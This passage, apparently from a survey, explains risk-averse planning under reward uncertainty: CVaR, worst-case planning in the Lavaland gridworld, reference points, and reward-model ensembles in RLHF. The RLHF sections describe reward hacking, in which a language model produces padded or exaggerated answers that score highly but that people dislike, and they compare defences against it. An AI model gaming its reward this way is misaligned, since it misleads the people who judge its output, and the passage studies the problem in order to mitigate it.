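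Randomisation also appears in one of the paper's tests, about a factory that can replace the parts of an ageing machine or do nothing. Replacement is expensive, while doing nothing usually costs little but risks damage whose cost is uncertain and can grow as the machine ages. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from a prior and set $\alpha$ to 0.99. The mean-reward policy never replaced parts, because doing nothing was cheaper on average. The policy for $\lambda=0$ always replaced them in the oldest of the four states and sometimes did so in the two states before it. Policies for intermediate values of $\lambda$ had a slightly lower expected return than the mean-reward policy but did much better in the tail.

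An agent that uses CVaR becomes less cautious as its belief narrows. For a normal belief, CVaR is the mean minus a fixed number of standard deviations (1.75 at $\alpha=0.9$, 2.06 at 0.95 and 2.67 at 0.99). The retailer who expected \$25 from an advertisement, with a standard deviation of \$10, would plan for about \$4.40 at $\alpha=0.95$. After four sales averaging \$40, it would plan for about \$17.90.

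*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhou, 2025) proves a similar result for known rewards and unknown transitions, with CVaR reapplied at every step. The agent tends to underestimate a policy's value, more so when $\alpha$ is higher, and the gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$ after $N$ observations. The theorem assumes that observations of the policy's actions keep accumulating. If the reward is hidden and nobody provides evidence about it, the agent stays as cautious as it was at the start.

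### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors tested worst-case planning in Lavaland, a gridworld version of their story about a designer who forgets to mention lava. The robot should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. Its training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps are 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. One agent took the written reward function literally. The other inferred a posterior from it and planned for the worst sampled reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues counted the share of runs in which each agent entered lava, in four versions of the problem:

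- **Side effects.** The robot can identify lava, but the training map contains none, so the written function is no evidence about its weight.
- **Reward hacking.** Two sensors agree during training. On lava, one reports grass and the other reports the target.
- **Raw observations.** The robot sees 50 numbers for each cell. The designer fits a linear reward function to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target, with rewards of 0.1, −0.2 and 1.
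- **Classified observations.** A classifier that knows only those three terrains labels every cell, and the reward depends on the label.

The cautious agent entered lava substantially less often than the literal agent in the first three versions. Both did worse in the fourth version. The classifier is fairly likely to mistake at least one lava cell for the target, and the labels also make it harder to infer which rewards are uncertain.

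The experiment didn't include a mean-reward agent. But if the prior for the lava weight is symmetric around zero, the posterior mean is also zero, because averaging cancels the negative weights against the positive ones. A mean-reward agent would then cross the lava, just as the literal agent does.

The designer also has to decide over what to take the worst case. Let $w_i$ be the sampled weights and $\phi$ the features. The agent can find the worst weights for a whole trajectory, or separately for each step:

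$$\max_\xi\min_i\sum_{s_t\in\xi} w_i^\top\phi(s_t)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_\xi\sum_{s_t\in\xi}\min_i w_i^\top\phi(s_t)$$

Suppose a path crosses one red cell and one blue cell. One sample gives red −5 and blue 4, and the other gives red 4 and blue −5. The path is worth −1 under either sample, so its worst case is −1. Taking the worst case at each step separately gives −10, which combines red's value from one sample with blue's value from the other.

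The per-step version is more pessimistic than any single candidate justifies, but it was substantially more robust in preliminary tests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this is because their samples cover the posterior only roughly. The per-step minimum needs one sample in which red is bad and another in which blue is bad, whereas the trajectory-wide minimum needs a single sample in which every dangerous terrain is bad. The per-step version is also an ordinary planning problem, with the reward $\min_i R_i(s)$ in each state.

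A cautious robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good. If the weight on a new terrain could be anything from −10 to 10, the robot treats the terrain as worth −10, whether it is lava or, in an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, "a giant pot of gold". They expect that asking the designer further questions will be the better use of the posterior.

In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023), an agent collects environments it encounters in use, asks a person which of several reward functions works best in each, and updates its belief about the reward function. While it is still learning, it plans with either the per-state minimum reward or the mean reward minus a multiple of the variance. Liampas calls the remaining problem "blindness to success".

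### Rewards need a reference point

Adding a constant to $R_2$ doesn't affect the mean-reward policy, but it can change what the worst-case rule picks:

| Option | $R_1$ | $R_2+100$ | Worst case | $R_2-100$ | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 92 | 10 | −108 | −108 |
| B | −8 | 110 | −8 | −90 | −90 |
| C | 3 | 103 | 3 | −97 | −97 |

Adding 100 makes the agent take A, and subtracting 100 makes it take B. In each case one candidate gives every option a lower reward than the other candidate does, so the agent optimises that candidate alone. The variance penalty has a similar defect, because after either change C is no longer worth the same under both candidates.

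Evidence from behaviour usually leaves such constants undetermined, so the agent has to measure rewards relative to something. If it subtracts the value of C under each candidate, any constant cancels. A becomes 7 and −11, B becomes −11 and 7, and C becomes 0 and 0, so the agent takes C. However, the choice depends on the reference. If the agent subtracts the value of A instead, the worst cases are 0 for A, −18 for B and −7 for C, so it takes A. The agent leaves the reference option only for an option that is better under every sampled candidate.

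Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points:

- **The initial state.** The robot tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure.
- **The average features of behaviour in training.** The robot tries to do what the written function would have made it do there.
- **All possible trajectories.** The robot subtracts $\log\int e^{w_i^\top\phi(\xi)}\,d\xi$, roughly a measure of how much reward is available under $w_i$, and prefers trajectories that compare well with the alternatives.

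The training features worked best. The paper attributes this to the similarity between the training and test maps, since the robot could usually find a path like those it knew. It suggests that the right choice will differ between situations.

In another of the BROIL paper's tests, the agent's route depends on whether its return is measured relative to the expert's. The expert walks over white cells to an exit, and the agent must plan from a corner where the shortest way out crosses red ones. The demonstration is evidence that red is worse than white, but it doesn't show by how much. An agent that considers only the tail of its own return takes a short cut through one red cell, because white cells may carry a penalty too and a detour crosses more of them. The mean-reward policy takes the same short cut. When the agent considers the tail of its return relative to the expert's, crossing red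 looks riskier because the expert never did it, so the agent avoids red altogether.

Brown and colleagues report that their policies beat two older methods in both average and tail performance in this test. They scored all the policies on samples from the posterior they had used to optimise their own. The comparison therefore shows that the planner works, but it doesn't test whether the posterior is right.

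### Ensembles of reward models

Chatbot developers face a version of the same problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a neural network called a reward model learns to predict which they prefer. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. With enough training, the language model may produce answers that score well but that people dislike, which is called reward hacking or overoptimisation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics involved, describes this as making decisions with a misspecified model and lists repetition, excessive length and exaggerated style as typical symptoms.

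Sampling from an exact posterior over large networks is impractical, so developers train several reward models and treat their disagreement as a rough measure of uncertainty. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares three ways to combine the models' scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. According to the paper, the mean offers no protection when a single model is badly wrong. If four models give a padded answer 0 and a fifth gives it 20, its mean is 4, which beats an honest answer that all five score at 3. The other two rules rank the honest answer higher, because the padded answer gets 0 under the minimum and −2.4 with a variance penalty of 0.1, while the honest answer stays at 3. The minimum is safe as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the answer.

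Objections in the following years were mostly about computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) criticizes the memory and computing time that several large models need, and seeks an uncertainty measure that works with one model. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that need less computation, including several output layers on one shared network and a single model made by averaging the parameters of several.

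*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) also keeps one reward model, and penalises an answer with features $h$ in proportion to

$$\sqrt{h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the features in answers from before reinforcement learning. The penalty is large for answers unlike those earlier ones. It amounts to a worst case over every reward function within a fixed distance of the learned one, so the method gets a cautious rule without training an ensemble.

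Recent results are more favourable to the plain mean. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a rate at which averaging reward models from different training runs reduces reward hacking. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, August 2026) compares the rules directly. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems, and five reward models together picked one answer per problem. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for 44 of the problems.

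| Rule for combining the scores | Correct answers picked, out of 120 |
| --- | --- |
| Best single model | 9 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean with a penalty for disagreement | 13 |
| Weights chosen to make errors cancel | 13 |
| CARE, which tries to correct for hidden common influences | 11 |

The minimum picked only one more correct answer than the mean, which is no evidence that it is better. Across all the problems, though, an ensemble of five models picked correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and it overestimated the quality of its choices by less.

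Picking the best of 32 answers is weak optimisation, and the test used only one task and a generator that gets 3% of its answers right. The argument for the minimum is strongest in reinforcement learning, which searches much harder for flaws, but these results don't show how the rules would compare there.

### Errors that all the models share

An ensemble can detect only errors on which its members disagree. Suppose all five models overrate long answers by 3 points. Each model gives 4 to a padded answer that deserves 1, and 3 to an honest answer that deserves 3. The padded answer then scores higher whether the policy uses the mean, the minimum or the penalised mean.

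Afrin and Shihab measure how much sharing there is by the correlation $\rho$ between the models' errors. If each of $J$ models has an error variance of $\sigma^2$, the variance of their mean error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

If the reward models' errors are independent, the variance of their average falls towards zero as the ensemble grows. But when the errors have a pairwise correlation of $\rho=0.5$, the variance is $0.6\sigma^2$ for five models and never falls below $0.5\sigma^2$, however many models are added. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

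Searching through more answers increases the remaining error. If the error in the mean reward has variance $v$ and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the score of the best of $K$ answers overstates its quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ on average, not counting any error shared by all answers to the question. For 32 answers, this bound is 2.6 standard deviations of the error.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that it is impossible to detect a shared error from the scores alone. Adding any amount $h$ to an answer's true quality and subtracting $h$ from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged, and therefore the disagreement between them too. Low disagreement therefore can't show whether the models are right or share an error.

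More varied models share fewer errors. In 2023 Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles work better when their members differ before they are fine-tuned as reward models, though all members still shared some failures. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, instead try to remove known biases such as a preference for longer responses. Their Bayesian model builds each reward from a few non-negative factors, which is meant to suppress misleading correlations, and they report substantially less overoptimisation.

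A developer needs evidence from outside the ensemble to find out whether its models still share an error. If that evidence comes from another learned judge, the judge's own random mistakes look exactly like an error that all the models share. Two outside judges with independent mistakes would solve this, because only the real shared error would appear in both comparisons. But two held-out judges in Afrin and Shihab's tests had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended questions, so it was unclear what either was measuring. Maths answers can be checked exactly, but a guarantee based on 80 pairs of answers was too loose to be useful. Afrin and Shihab estimate that a useful guarantee would take about 100,000 pairs.

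### The defence of the mean

If the posterior is right and the rewards measure everything the designer cares about, caution can only lower the expected return. Taking C instead of A at a probability of 0.7 lowers it by 1.6. Over 100 separate decisions like this, an agent that always takes A has an expected total return of 460, and about 97% of the time it gets more than the 300 it would get by always taking C.

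A designer who thinks −8 understates how bad the result is should lower the number. If A were worth −14 under $R_2$, its mean would be 2.8, and the mean-reward policy would choose C without any special rule.

There is also little reason to worry about optimisers if the posterior is right. In the example with 32 options, the estimates were raw measurements. A Bayesian agent that knows how large the errors are halves each estimate, expects about 1.5 from the best option, and gets about 1.5. If some measurements were noisier than others, the agent would shrink those estimates more, so it would often pass over an option that looks excellent on weak evidence, even though it maximises only the mean.

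The case for risk aversion therefore depends on distrust of the posterior. The agent in the running example should take A only if the probability of $R_1$ is above 0.61. If the agent assigns $R_1$ a probability of 0.7 but $R_1$ is true only half the time in such situations, A gives 1 on average and C gives 3. Errors of this size are plausible because people misjudge how rational a demonstrator is, and reward models trained on the same data share mistakes.

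A defender of the mean-reward policy would account for distrust of the posterior in the belief itself. Suppose the designer thinks the 0.7 probability of $R_1$ is reliable with probability $t$, and that otherwise the two candidates are equally likely. The probability of $R_1$ is then $0.5+0.2t$, and the mean-reward policy takes C if $t$ is below 5/9. This is more consistent than a penalty chosen by hand, but the designer must say how the posterior might be wrong. For a simple agent with two candidates, that means choosing one number, $t$. Nobody knows how to do it for a reward model with billions of parameters, so a cautious rule may be the best available substitute.

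All the cautious rules start from the same posterior, which leaves a serious gap. They help when the posterior gives a bad case too little probability, but not when it leaves the bad case out. If $R_2$ is missing from the agent's samples, A has a worst case of 10 and zero variance, so the agent takes A under every rule in this section. Worst-case planning kept the robot out of the lava because some of the sampled reward functions penalised lava.
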